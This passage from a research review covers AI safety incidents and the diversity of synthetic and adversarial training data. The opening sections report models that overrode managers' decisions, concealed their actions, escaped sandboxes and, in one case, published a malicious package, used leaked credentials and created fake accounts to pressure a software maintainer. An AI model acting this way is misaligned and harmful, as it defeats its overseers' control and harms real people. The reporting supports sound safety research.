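As of May 2026, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had a perfect score on the blackmail test, and Anthropic had applied the methods described above to every production model since Opus 4.5. But one company ran all the experiments, using its own models and mostly its own tests. The researchers worked mainly with small and medium-sized models, and they can't fully explain why some of the methods work. They also don't claim that the methods stop a model from exploiting flaws in how a task is scored.

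Newly written scenarios still produced failures. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put models in charge of a fictional experiment that would remove an AI's ability to report on its inner states. The AI had already objected, and its managers had overruled it. Five Claude models, from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.8, blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 39 of 100 runs. They told the team each time, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro hid what it had done in 11 of its 20 runs. The researchers had refined the scenario partly by trying it on Opus 4.5, so the rates don't predict behavior in ordinary use. The results do show that a model with a perfect score on blackmail can still override people in other ways.

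More serious failures followed outside simulations. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public repository of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and one leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database. The model kept asserting that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real.

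Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The company found no single root cause, but it connects the fault to training that Mythos 5 didn't receive. Anthropic had built some tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, and it rewarded the model only for accepting failure without trying to get around the obstacle. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without. Employees found the version without them more usable, and its slightly worse results on alignment tests were within the usual variation between runs, so Anthropic released it.

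The company now considers this a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. In a later experiment, it took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through reinforcement learning and trained it with a larger set of such alignment tasks. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10, the average score for biased reasoning fell from 5.2 at the midpoint to 2.8. The released model, trained from the same midpoint, averaged 4.1. The comparison is imperfect because the released model had also learned to ask fewer unnecessary clarifying questions, which might have made it less inclined to check whether it was allowed to do something. The company had thought of the missing examples and written them, but left them out, partly because the available tests showed little benefit from them.

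Anthropic suggests another gap. Many training tasks take place in simulations, so a model may assume it is in one whenever it is unsure. In about 0.025 percent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that a website or application was fake. The websites and applications in those episodes were fake, but the website in the incident was real.

The company's tests had a similar gap. It had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. After the incidents, it built simulated versions, along with coding tasks that a model could complete only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox, a closed working environment. It also gave METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, wide access to transcripts and staff to investigate the incidents.

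| Model | Severely harmful act in the hacking exercise (% of runs) | Attempt to leave the sandbox (% of runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21 | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39 | 35 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82 | 59 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31 | 15 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33 | 0 |

The newest models tried to leave the sandbox less often than earlier ones. Severely harmful acts did not clearly become rarer, if Mythos 5 is excluded as an exception. Anthropic cautions against ranking the models closely, because an automated tester tried to provoke them. The newest models committed severely harmful acts only after correctly concluding that the environment was fake. Anthropic also suspects that the sandbox attempts come mainly from training tasks that rewarded cheating. That would be a fault in the existing training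 rather than a missing case, and more examples of good conduct might not correct it.

A separate incident occurred at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 acted outside the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the most severe case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted. The testers had not told the model not to manipulate people. Cyber Daily quotes the institute as saying it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

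*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in simulated repetitions, Mythos 5 often attacked even where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. The finding doesn't identify any missing training examples, but it complicates the result from Anthropic's experiments, in which practice in giving ethical advice carried over to a model's own actions. In these attacks, Mythos 5 could give the right judgment when asked and still act against it.

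Newer Claude models behaved better in this scenario too. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being evaluated. To the extent that it came from awareness, it may not carry over to real use.

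## Whether model-written examples widen coverage

Claude wrote most of the examples that Anthropic used to repair the gap in Claude's safety training, and models wrote most of the answers in the *Olmo 3* data. Language models have learned from descriptions of far more situations than any one person has met, but when someone asks them for examples, they often produce the same few cases and leave out unusual ones that their training data covered.

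### Models with the crowdworkers' instructions

Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, compared hypotheses written by crowdworkers and by language models. They gave Llama 2 70B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4 the instructions that SNLI's crowdworkers had received and about a third of the same photo captions. Each model wrote the hypotheses for 133,629 training pairs. The researchers then trained BERT to guess the label from the hypothesis alone, separately on each model's data and on an equally large part of SNLI. The table shows the percentage of labels BERT guessed correctly, where chance is about 33.

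| Author of the training hypotheses | Tested on crowdworkers | Tested on Llama 2 | Tested on Mistral | Tested on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 72 | 70 | 65 | 88 |
| Llama 2 | 58 | 91 | 70 | 81 |
| Mistral | 51 | 77 | 86 | 72 |
| GPT-4 | 65 | 73 | 68 | 96 |

When the training and test hypotheses had the same author, the classifier predicted the label correctly 72 percent of the time for crowdworkers and 86 to 96 percent for the models. The models' hypotheses therefore revealed the label much more often. The researchers checked 300 pairs from each dataset and agreed with 94 percent of GPT-4's labels and 93 percent of SNLI's, so careless labeling doesn't explain the difference, at least for GPT-4.

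Repetition is a better explanation. For a caption about two women hiking in the wilderness, GPT-4 wrote the contradiction "Two women are swimming in a pool." This is valid, but "swimming in a pool" appears in more than 10,000 of the roughly 44,500 contradictions GPT-4 wrote. The crowdworkers' favorite words for contradictions were far less common. Mistral similarly kept describing people sitting on a bench.

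The models' examples otherwise resembled the crowdworkers'. They included vague entailments about a "person" outdoors and hypotheses made neutral by adding feelings or purposes. The models also reused words from the instructions, such as "There" and "couch", much as people copy sample items.

Proebsting and Poliak note that classifiers trained on one model's data do better on other models' data than on SNLI. This might be because the models share habits with each other, or because SNLI's hypotheses are harder to classify, since every classifier does poorly on them, including the one trained on them. Comparing classifiers on the same test data avoids this problem. On GPT-4's hypotheses, the classifier trained on crowdworkers' data scores 88 percent, ahead of those trained on Llama 2 (81) and Mistral (72). On the other two models' data, it is at most seven points behind the best classifier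 trained on a different model. The models seem to share many habits with people as well as with each other, and to follow them more consistently than people do. They may have learned some of these habits from SNLI itself. Their hypotheses share few words with SNLI's, but a model can learn a dataset's style without copying its sentences.

These three models date from 2023 and are far weaker than current ones, but newer models also repeat themselves, at least in fiction. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, had 20 models write 44,782 stories in four languages. With ordinary prompts, two characters picked at random from a model's stories had the same name 7.3 percent of the time on average. The rate would be about the same if each name were drawn at random from a list of 14. Elara and Elias were among the most common names.

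### Why generated cases cluster

Typicality bias, the tendency of judges to prefer familiar text, could produce this kind of repetition even if every judge also recognized quality. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, show how. Write *p*(*y* | *x*) for the probability that a pretrained model gives response *y* to prompt *x*, which serves as a measure of how typical the response is. Suppose a reward model has learned from the judges to give the score

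*r*(*x*, *y*) = *q*(*x*, *y*) + *a* log *p*(*y* | *x*),

where *q* is the true quality of the response and *a* is the weight that judges give to typicality. (The full version has a noise term that depends only on the prompt and cancels out later.)

The developer then trains the model to earn high scores without moving too far from the pretrained model. The standard objective is the average score minus *b* times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities are from *p*. A large *b* keeps the model close to its starting point. The distribution that maximizes this objective is proportional to *p*(*y* | *x*) exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/*b*). Substituting the formula for *r* turns the typicality term into an extra power of *p*, because exp((*a*/*b*) log *p*) = *p*^(*a*/*b*). The trained model's probability for a response is therefore

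π(*y* | *x*) ∝ *p*(*y* | *x*)^*g* exp(*q*(*x*, *y*)/*b*), with *g* = 1 + *a*/*b*,

where ∝ means "proportional to". If judges don't care about typicality, *a* is zero, *g* is 1, and only quality changes the pretrained probabilities. If *a* is positive, *g* is greater than 1, and common responses become even more common.

Suppose the refund shop asks a model for dialogues, and the pretrained model would write about lost receipts 60 percent of the time, damaged goods 30 percent and gifts 10 percent. Assume that all three kinds are equally good, so the quality term makes no difference. If *g* = 2, each probability is squared, which gives 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing by their sum, 0.46, gives about 78, 20 and 2 percent. In 1,000 dialogues, the number about gifts falls from 100 to about 22.

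To estimate *a*, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each response separately for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses with equal correctness ratings and checked whether the more typical response was rated more helpful. Their estimate of *a* was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which pretrained model they used to measure typicality, with a standard error of about 0.07. An increase of one standard deviation in typicality multiplied the odds of being rated more helpful by 1.4 to 1.5. In four other preference datasets, the preferred response was the more typical one 54 to 62 percent of the time. Some of those labels came from language models, so the bias isn't limited to human raters.

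This is good evidence that judges favor typical responses, but it doesn't show that they are wrong to. Two equally correct responses can differ in clarity, and the more typical one may be easier to follow. The estimate also can't be used directly in the formula for *g*, because the researchers measured typicality by the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the total for the whole response. For responses of 100 tokens, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of 0.0057 on the total. Even a small weight can matter, because the probabilities of whole texts differ by enormous factors, but the data don't establish that a real model has a *g* near 2.

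Preference data also can't explain all the clustering. Zhang and colleagues asked successive versions of Tulu 3 70B, an open model, to continue poems, and scored how much the results differed in meaning. The score fell from 45.4 percent for the pretrained version to 20.8 after fine-tuning on demonstrations and 10.8 after preference training, so the larger drop came before the model had learned from any preferences. Repetition in the demonstrations may be partly responsible. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced a recurring pattern involving the name Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in an open model's post-training data.

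### Models that know more than they produce

A model whose outputs cluster may still know about other cases. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it answered 42 in 78 percent of calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52 percent of calls. Models from five other families also picked certain numbers disproportionately often.

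The researchers then asked GPT-4o to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. It answered A in all 200 calls. Asked instead to describe the distribution in one call, it correctly gave 70 and 30 percent. Over five such tasks, the average error was 0.52 for separate answers and 0.03 for descriptions. (The error is the share of the probability that would have to move to another answer to match the target.)

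Jang and colleagues found that training a model to follow instructions made its sampling worse. Qwen2.5 7B had an average error of 0.20 after pretraining and 0.54 after instruction training, while a version with further pretraining on code had an error of 0.17. Mistral 7B also got worse, though its developer describes only fine-tuning on demonstrations, not preference training. This supports the suspicion that demonstrations contribute to clustering.

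A shop that sends 200 separate requests for "a refund dialogue" may therefore get 200 dialogues with a typical customer, even though the model could have listed other cases, such as gifts, duplicate orders and goods damaged in the post.

A model's responses can be too varied as well as too uniform. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, divided the similarity among a model's responses to a prompt by the similarity among people's responses, so a ratio above 1 means that the model is too uniform and a ratio below 1 means that it is too varied. On survey questions, three of the four small models they tested had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models wrote more varied solutions than people did. Fine-tuning on enough human responses brought the ratio close to 1,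 whether it started above or below.

A ratio of 1 doesn't guarantee good coverage, because it compares only the amount of variety, not which responses provide it. If real customers bring lost receipts, damaged goods and gifts in proportions of 60, 30 and 10 percent, a generator that produces them in proportions of 10, 30 and 60 percent still has a ratio of exactly 1. The repair also requires real responses, which an author who has overlooked a kind of case doesn't have.

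### Asking for several answers at once

Models can describe a range of responses better than they can sample from it, so Zhang and colleagues propose "verbalized sampling", which asks for several responses in one request, each with an estimated probability. When they used an ordinary prompt to ask a model for stories beginning "Without a goodbye", the three published examples all opened with a woman named Elara vanishing from her partner's bed. With verbalized sampling, the three examples were about an email from a departing friend, the last star going out and a disc jockey who collapses at work.

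They also tested the method for generating training data. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote 1,000 competition mathematics problems under each kind of request, another model wrote the solutions, and the researchers fine-tuned three small models on the problems and solutions. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics tests.

| Request to the generator | Accuracy after training (%) |
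|---|---|
| No added training | 32.8 |
| One problem at a time | 30.6 |
| Five problems at a time | 34.3 |
| Five at a time, with probabilities | 36.1 |
| Five at a time, with probabilities, over several turns | 37.5 |

Training on problems written one at a time made the models worse than no training. Asking for five problems at once improved on that result by 3.7 points, and also asking for probabilities added another 1.8.

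How much the probabilities add depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues also had people rate the variety of pairs of texts from 1 to 4. For jokes, the average was 1.83 for separate requests, 2.93 for lists and 3.01 for lists with probabilities, so the list alone produced nearly all of the gain. The averages were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39 for poems, and 2.74, 2.76 and 3.06 for stories, so most of the gain on those tasks came from the probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares the two kinds of list on simple questions with many valid answers. With up to 100 answers per question, GPT-4o covered 92.8 percent of the valid answers when asked for all of them, and 87.2 percent when also asked for probabilities. For Llama 8B, the figures were 92.4 and 93.8 percent. When a plain list does well, it is probably because the earlier answers are in the model's context, so it can avoid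 repeating them.

### Remembering earlier batches

Zhang and colleagues found that quality falls when a model writes too many items in one list, so an author who needs thousands of examples has to send many requests. Each request normally starts without any record of the earlier ones.

Lingo and Chhajer (2026), in *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, measured the effect by asking GPT-5 mini 200 times for a batch of five exam questions. In the last 50 batches, 34 percent of the questions were near-copies of questions in the first 50 batches. The figure was 4 percent for sustainable packaging ideas and 8.4 percent for creative writing prompts.

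Their remedy stores every accepted item and rejects new ones that are too similar. It also discards items the model rates as obvious and rewrites the prompt for each batch to point toward neglected categories. This reduced near-copies to zero in all three subjects, but the filter alone guarantees that result because the test used the same definition of a near-copy.

The number of distinct clusters of ideas is more informative. In the packaging task, three runs with the full method produced 17 or 18 clusters each, while three runs of ordinary prompting produced 2, 14 and 17. A single run that only removed near-copies produced 9, which suggests that changing the prompt helps more than filtering. But these counts depend heavily on the minimum cluster size. When it was three ideas instead of five, ordinary prompting produced more clusters than the full method.

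Stricter filters also leave fewer examples. For the exam questions, the default similarity limit left 54 training examples for one classifier, which scored 12.7 percent. A looser limit left 164, and the score rose to 44.9 percent.

Mozo Quesada and colleagues gave their story generators a similar memory for names. Forbidding a fixed list of names mostly led the generators to overuse new ones, and more than halved the share of names that real people have. Their own method asks for several sets of names with probabilities, keeps a running count of the names used, and favors sets whose names have appeared less often. It cut the chance that two characters share a name from 7.3 to 0.4 percent. Most of that reduction came from asking for names separately, in sets with probabilities, and the rest came from the running count. The method tracks only names, so the stories could still have the same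 plot.

### Rewriting real data and mixing generators

A developer with real data can ask a model to rewrite it, so that the variety comes from the people who wrote the originals. In *Generative Data Refinement*, Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 1.5 Pro to remove offensive content from 100,000 pairs of messages from the forum 4chan. For comparison, the same model wrote 100,000 short conversations from scratch. The rewritten examples shared about as many two-word sequences with each other as the originals did, with an average overlap score of 0.0038 compared with 0.0037 for the originals. The conversations written from scratch overlapped more, with a score of 0.012, and a map of their meanings showed several dense clusters that neither of the other datasets had.

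Some of that difference may come from the forum, since nobody told the generator to imitate 4chan's range of subjects. Rewriting also can't add a kind of case missing from the source, but it has the advantage that the source contains cases the developer never thought of. The shop's old customer emails, for example, would probably include a few about gifts.

Another option is to use several generators, and *No Single Best Model for Diversity* proposes a router that chooses among models. As with human authors, this helps less when the models share more habits. Mozo Quesada and colleagues found that favorite names differ from model to model, so a mixture would make each one less common. In the inference data, GPT-4's swimming pools and Mistral's benches would also appear less often. But a classifier trained on one model's hypotheses correctly labeled between 68 and 81 percent of another's, so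 much of what reveals the label would remain.

### New wording without new kinds of case

Most of these measurements compare texts by their words or by their overall meaning. Two refund dialogues can differ in both and still follow the same steps, with the customer explaining the problem, the assistant asking for a receipt, and the customer providing it. A thousand such dialogues could each involve a different product without showing the model what to do when the receipt is missing.

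In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Asthana, Ion and Collins Thompson (2026) tried to measure this deeper kind of variety in mathematics tutoring. They described each conversation by features such as how often the tutor gives hints, how long the student stays confused and whether the problem gets solved. They then had GPT-5.6 Terra write 1,500 conversations, using real examples and scenarios drawn from records of real sessions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the generated conversations scored 0.09 for how much of the range of real conversations they covered, while a fresh sample of real conversations scored 0.96. About 23 percent of the generated conversations were also unlike any real ones, compared with 5 percent of the fresh sample.

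The figure depends on how strictly one defines coverage. Conversations generated by Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.00 on the same measure, but on a looser measure that ignored style, 67 percent of real conversations had a generated one reasonably close to them.

To improve coverage, the researchers trained a small network on 2,500 real conversations to plan the sequence of moves, such as a probing question followed by a confused reply, and then had a language model write the words. They designed the network to produce plans in proportion to how well each one matched the real data, and coverage rose to 0.57. A second network, trained only to maximize that match, mostly produced one kind of conversation and reached 0.17. Both coverage figures are for the planned moves, and the researchers did not check whether the final text always followed the plan.

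They also trained classifiers on the generated conversations and tested them on real ones. A classifier predicting whether a student's confusion would be resolved scored 0.50 when trained on GPT-5.6 Terra's unplanned conversations, 0.65 when trained on planned conversations and 0.79 when trained on real ones. None of the generated datasets helped much in detecting conversations that had drifted off topic. Classifiers trained on generated data scored 0.48 to 0.50 on this task, compared with 0.48 for always giving the most common answer and 0.89 for training on real data.

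### Whether a list of scenarios moves the problem up a level

Developers often try to increase variety by listing scenarios or personas and asking a model for examples of each. Asthana and colleagues object that such a list limits variety to what its designer anticipates. For example, if nobody lists gifts, generating more dialogues won't produce any about them.

Generating examples from an author's list can still widen coverage a great deal, even though the author's habits shape the list, provided that it contains features to combine instead of complete cases. In the shop with ten yes-or-no features, an author who wrote whole dialogues covered 60 of the 1,024 kinds of case. Suppose the author lists the features instead but forgets that a purchase can be a gift. The other nine features combine into 512 kinds, so the generated dialogues could cover half of all kinds instead of 6 percent. Every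 gift return would still be missing, but the author would have covered hundreds of combinations without imagining each one. The requests that Anthropic built from pairs of conflicting values use random combination to similar effect.

A list of features controls only what the author puts into the request, and the model may fill in the rest in its usual way. The tutoring scenarios came from real sessions rather than a designer's imagination, but the conversations the model wrote from them covered little of the real range. An author who wants unusual outcomes may have to specify how the conversation develops as well as how it starts. The safe responses in Aegis2, for example, offer several courses of action besides a direct refusal.

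Personas look less promising. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o descriptions of survey respondents and repeated each question 50 times. The answer never changed for 57 percent of persona-question pairs. Combining the answers of 100 personas gave an error of 0.46 compared with real survey results, while a single request to describe how the population would answer gave an error of 0.22. The single request remained more accurate even when the personas matched the actual respondents.

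### When variety helps

More variety doesn't always make better training data. In *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025) generated datasets with seven levels of variety for two tasks, answering questions about long texts and completing short stories. They reduced variety in the questions by replacing some of the new items with paraphrases, and controlled variety in the stories by changing the number of topics the generator could draw on. They fine-tuned three models, with 124 million to 8 billion parameters, on these datasets and tested them on real examples.

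Models generally did better as variety increased, but at every level they did worse than models trained on the same amount of real data. When real and generated examples were mixed, moderate variety helped if real examples were scarce and the generated ones stayed close to them, but very high variety did harm. In the story task, adding topics also moved the generated data further from the real stories, with the measured divergence rising from 2.45 at the lowest level of variety to 3.02 at the highest. The experiment therefore doesn't fully separate the effect of variety from the effect of unrealistic examples.

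The study measures variety by the share of five-word sequences that are unique, which reflects wording more than kinds of case. It also scores models by their average error on ordinary examples. If gifts make up 1 percent of real returns but 20 percent of the generated dialogues, the dialogues no longer match the real mix of returns, and better handling of gifts barely improves an average over ordinary customers. The shop might still accept that mismatch to handle gifts better. Dialogues that no real customer would start are a greater concern, and a generator that discards its obvious ideas may well write more of them. In Lingo and Chhajer's packaging task, the rule against obvious ideas would have rejected 852 of 1,000 ordinary suggestions, and 826 of those 852 were not near-copies of anything else.

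## Whether adversarial examples widen coverage

A request for variety produces cases that differ from one another, but the model in training may already handle many of them. Adversarial data collection uses that model's mistakes to find cases worth adding. The usual procedure has six steps:

1. An author writes an input and the answer it should get.
2. The current model, known as the target, answers at once, and the author sees whether it was wrong.
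3. The author tries again, often with a bonus for each mistake found.
4. Other people check that the author's own answer is correct.
5. The developer keeps the valid inputs, either all of them or only those that the target got wrong.
6. The developer trains a model on the collected examples and may use it as the target in another round.

The check in step 4 becomes more important as the target improves. Suppose 5 of 100 questions have a wrong official answer and the target answers 80 percent of the other 95 correctly. It makes 19 real mistakes, but its answers to the five faulty questions also look like mistakes, so those questions make up 21 percent of the apparent successes. If the target answers 95 percent of the valid questions correctly, about half of the apparent successes come from the author's errors.

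### Questions written to beat a model

The main experiments with human authors date from 2021 and used BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. These models are far weaker than current ones, so the scores are out of date, but the experiments still show how trying to fool a model changes what people write.

*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomized study with 984 crowdworkers, 741 of whom wrote questions. Each writer read the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article and wrote five questions that the passage answers. Writers were randomly assigned to write questions that BERT would answer incorrectly, to do the same for ELECTRA, or to work without a model. Everyone earned 75 cents for five questions. Those assigned a model earned another 15 cents for each question it got wrong, so they could double their pay.

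The researchers built three training sets of 11,330 questions each from about 50,000 questions per group, with the same number of questions per passage. The first set contained only questions that BERT had answered incorrectly. The second was a random sample of all the questions people had written to try to make BERT fail, including the ones it answered correctly. The third contained ordinary questions. The table shows how often models trained on each set gave exactly the right answer, averaged over three older adversarial datasets and over 12 outside datasets on subjects such as biomedicine, news and trivia.

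| Trained model and test | Only questions that beat BERT (%) | All adversarial questions (%) | Ordinary questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, adversarial sets | 16.9 | 19.5 | 17.7 |
| RoBERTa, adversarial sets | 32.8 | 33.5 | 24.3 |
| ELECTRA, adversarial sets | 20.6 | 24.0 | 20.6 |
| BERT, outside sets | 23.4 | 30.2 | 33.2 |
| RoBERTa, outside sets | 38.0 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| ELECTRA, outside sets | 29.5 | 34.5 | 35.9 |

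Training on adversarial questions usually improved performance on other adversarial questions, by about nine points for RoBERTa. On the outside datasets, training on ordinary questions gave the best average for all three models. For BERT, it was significantly better on 9 of the 12 datasets.

Most of that loss came from keeping only the questions that BERT got wrong. Training RoBERTa on everything the adversarial writers produced lowered its score on the outside sets by 1.3 points compared with training on ordinary questions, and keeping only the questions BERT got wrong lowered it by another 4.6. Faulty questions may explain part of this, because other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions.

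The successful questions also had an unusual mix of types. In validation sets of 1,130 questions, 148 ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 103 in the set of all adversarial questions and 50 in the set of those that beat BERT. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so writers learned to avoid asking for them. Numerical reasoning appeared in 7 of 100 ordinary questions and 18 of 100 adversarial ones. The larger share of numerical questions seems to have helped on DROP, the dataset about numerical reasoning, where RoBERTa scored 38.1 percent after training on all the adversarial questions and 24.4 percent after training on ordinary ones.

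Adding the new questions to 23,100 existing ones gave better results. RoBERTa averaged 47.0 percent on the outside sets when the added questions were the full range of adversarial ones, and 47.7 percent when they were ordinary ones. On the adversarial sets, the averages were 37.0 and 28.7. Using adversarial questions instead of ordinary ones thus raised the average on the adversarial sets by about eight points and lowered it on the outside sets by less than one, provided that the unsuccessful attempts stayed in the data. With only the successful attempts, the outside average fell to 42.2.

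### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Kaushik and colleagues ran a single round with fixed targets. To study the effect over time, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, ran 20 rounds of natural language inference. They used only ten premises, each a paragraph from an old book, to keep this affordable. In each round, three groups of workers each wrote 550 hypotheses. One group had no model, one had a fixed target, and one had a target retrained after every round on everything that group had written. At least three other workers labeled each hypothesis without seeing the author's label, and the researchers dropped hypotheses on which the labelers disagreed.

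Researchers wrote the test's roughly 1,000 hypotheses about the same ten paragraphs, without a target. The model trained on ordinary data was the most accurate for the first four rounds, but then its accuracy leveled off. By round 20, the model trained on data from the updated target was the most accurate at 84.4 percent, compared with 93.2 percent for people. It made 26 percent fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which implies that the ordinary-data model was about 79 percent accurate. The model trained on data from the fixed target came second, and all the differences were statistically significant.

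Each adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, because workers took longer to write and check it. Wallace and colleagues still consider adversarial examples better value over many rounds, since further ordinary examples were adding little.

| Measure | No target | Fixed target | Updated target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples that passed the check | 7,684 | 7,102 | 6,911 |
| Distinct two-word sequences | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
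| Similarity to the closest other example | 41.2 | 41.9 | 39.5 |
| Labels predicted from the hypothesis alone (%) | 75.4 | 69.3 | 69.7 |
| Test accuracy of a newer model, ALBERT (%) | 83.1 | 84.6 | 85.8 |

Using any target model made the label harder to predict from the hypothesis alone, but only the updated target made the examples more varied than ordinary ones. Examples written against the fixed target were slightly less varied. Workers kept beating that model at a steady rate, so they had little reason to abandon a trick that worked. ALBERT had never been a target, so its scores show that the examples did more than correct one model's quirks.

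### Writers with a generator

Writing questions that a model gets wrong takes effort, and a generator can help by suggesting a first draft. In *Models in the Loop* (Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues, 2021), a writer highlighted an answer in a passage, a language model proposed a question, and the writer could accept, edit or ignore it. The researchers collected 2,000 checked examples in each of 20 settings, trained ELECTRA on each set, and scored it by how many words its answers shared with the correct ones. The table shows five of these settings. In the last two, the generator was trained on adversarial questions, and writers were shown the generated questions that the target model answered worst.

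| Setting | Seconds per question | Questions that beat the target (%) | Score on hardest adversarial set | Score on outside sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no generator | 57.2 | 0.63 | 21.1 | 52.0 |
| Ordinary, generator's likeliest questions | 37.5 | 0.62 | 20.3 | 53.6 |
| Adversarial, no generator | 61.5 | 1.86 | 26.9 | 58.8 |
| Adversarial, generator proposes questions | 63.9 | 6.30 | 28.1 | 56.7 |
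| Adversarial, generator also proposes answers | 44.2 | 9.46 | 30.3 | 55.2 |

When the generator also proposed answers, it made adversarial writing faster and raised the share of successful questions fivefold, so one verified success took 11 minutes of work instead of 81. But none of the 15 adversarial settings with a generator matched the 58.8 points that unassisted adversarial writing achieved on the outside sets, so more successes against the target didn't mean wider coverage. Bartolo and colleagues found that the best setting depended on the test, and that generators trained on adversarial questions helped most on the hardest adversarial sets.

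### Why the results differ

The amount of data alone doesn't explain why these studies disagree. With 2,000 examples, unassisted adversarial writing beat ordinary writing by almost seven points on outside data, whereas with 11,330 examples in the randomized study, it did worse than ordinary writing on a similar collection of tests. In the 20-round study, adversarial data was behind until there were about 1,400 verified examples.

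Updating the target helps but isn't essential. Data collected against the fixed target also overtook ordinary data by round 20, and Bartolo and colleagues never updated their target.

A better explanation is which examples the researchers kept for training. Bartolo et al. and Wallace et al. kept every example that passed the check, including those the target model had answered correctly. Kaushik et al. got their worst results when they trained only on examples that fooled the model, which left out the kinds of case it handled well. Adding counterexamples to preference data can overcorrect in a similar way.

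Filtering existing data by difficulty has a similar drawback. Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized but not Robust?*, discarded the easiest 90 percent of SNLI. Average accuracy on outside inference tests rose from 61.7 to 65.8 percent, but accuracy on SNLI's own test fell from 89.6 to 62.6 percent. In question answering and image classification, such filtering reduced accuracy even on outside tests.

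The strength of the target model may explain some of the remaining difference. In the randomized study, writers beat BERT with roughly a quarter of their questions, so they could concentrate on known weaknesses such as arithmetic. Bartolo and colleagues used a much stronger target, which unassisted writers beat less than 2 percent of the time. The benefit of their data must have come mainly from questions that failed to beat the model but were harder or more varied because the writers had tried to beat it. This explanation is a conjecture, since none of the three studies varied only the target's strength.

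The tests also measured different things. The 20-round study tested models on the same ten paragraphs they had trained on. On HANS and part of MNLI, all the final models did about as well as the model they had started from. Twenty rounds evidently covered more of the possible statements about those ten paragraphs, but not other kinds of text. As with the Claude models trained on situations close to a blackmail test, doing well on cases close to the training data doesn't establish that a model will do well on others.

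### Where the target fails and the author looks

When a developer keeps only the successes, a case enters the data only if an author tries it and the target gets it wrong. If *a*ᵢ is the share of attempts that involve kind *i*, and *m*ᵢ is the target's error rate on that kind, then its share of the successes is

*a*ᵢ*m*ᵢ / Σⱼ *a*ⱼ*m*ⱼ.

Suppose an author makes 1,000 attempts to trick the refund bot into a mistake, and the shop keeps only the successful ones for retraining. For simplicity, assume that retraining fixes most of the bot's mistakes about damaged goods and changes nothing else.

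| Kind of case | Attempts | Errors before retraining | Kept in round 1 | Errors after retraining | Kept in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost receipt | 600 | 5% | 30 | 5% | 30 |
| Damaged goods | 390 | 20% | 78 | 2% | 8 |
| Gift | 10 | 50% | 5 | 50% | 5 |
| Duplicate order | 0 | 60% | 0 | 60% | 0 |

Gifts make up 1 percent of the attempts, 4 percent of the examples the shop keeps in round 1, and 12 percent of those it keeps in round 2. Updating the target can thus shift the data toward rarer cases. Each example also takes more attempts to find, since the same 1,000 attempts yield 113 examples in round 1 and 43 in round 2. Duplicate orders never appear in the data because the author never tries one, even though the bot handles them worst.

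Real authors also change their attempts as they go. A bonus for each success encourages them to repeat whatever worked, so this author would probably write even more about damaged goods. Authors trying to make a model fail can also write cases that no user would produce. One worker in the randomized study asked for the number "one digit less than the largest number in the passage", despite instructions not to write such questions. Kaushik and colleagues suggest giving authors existing questions to edit, which would make them start from a wider range of questions.

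### Choosing varied safety examples

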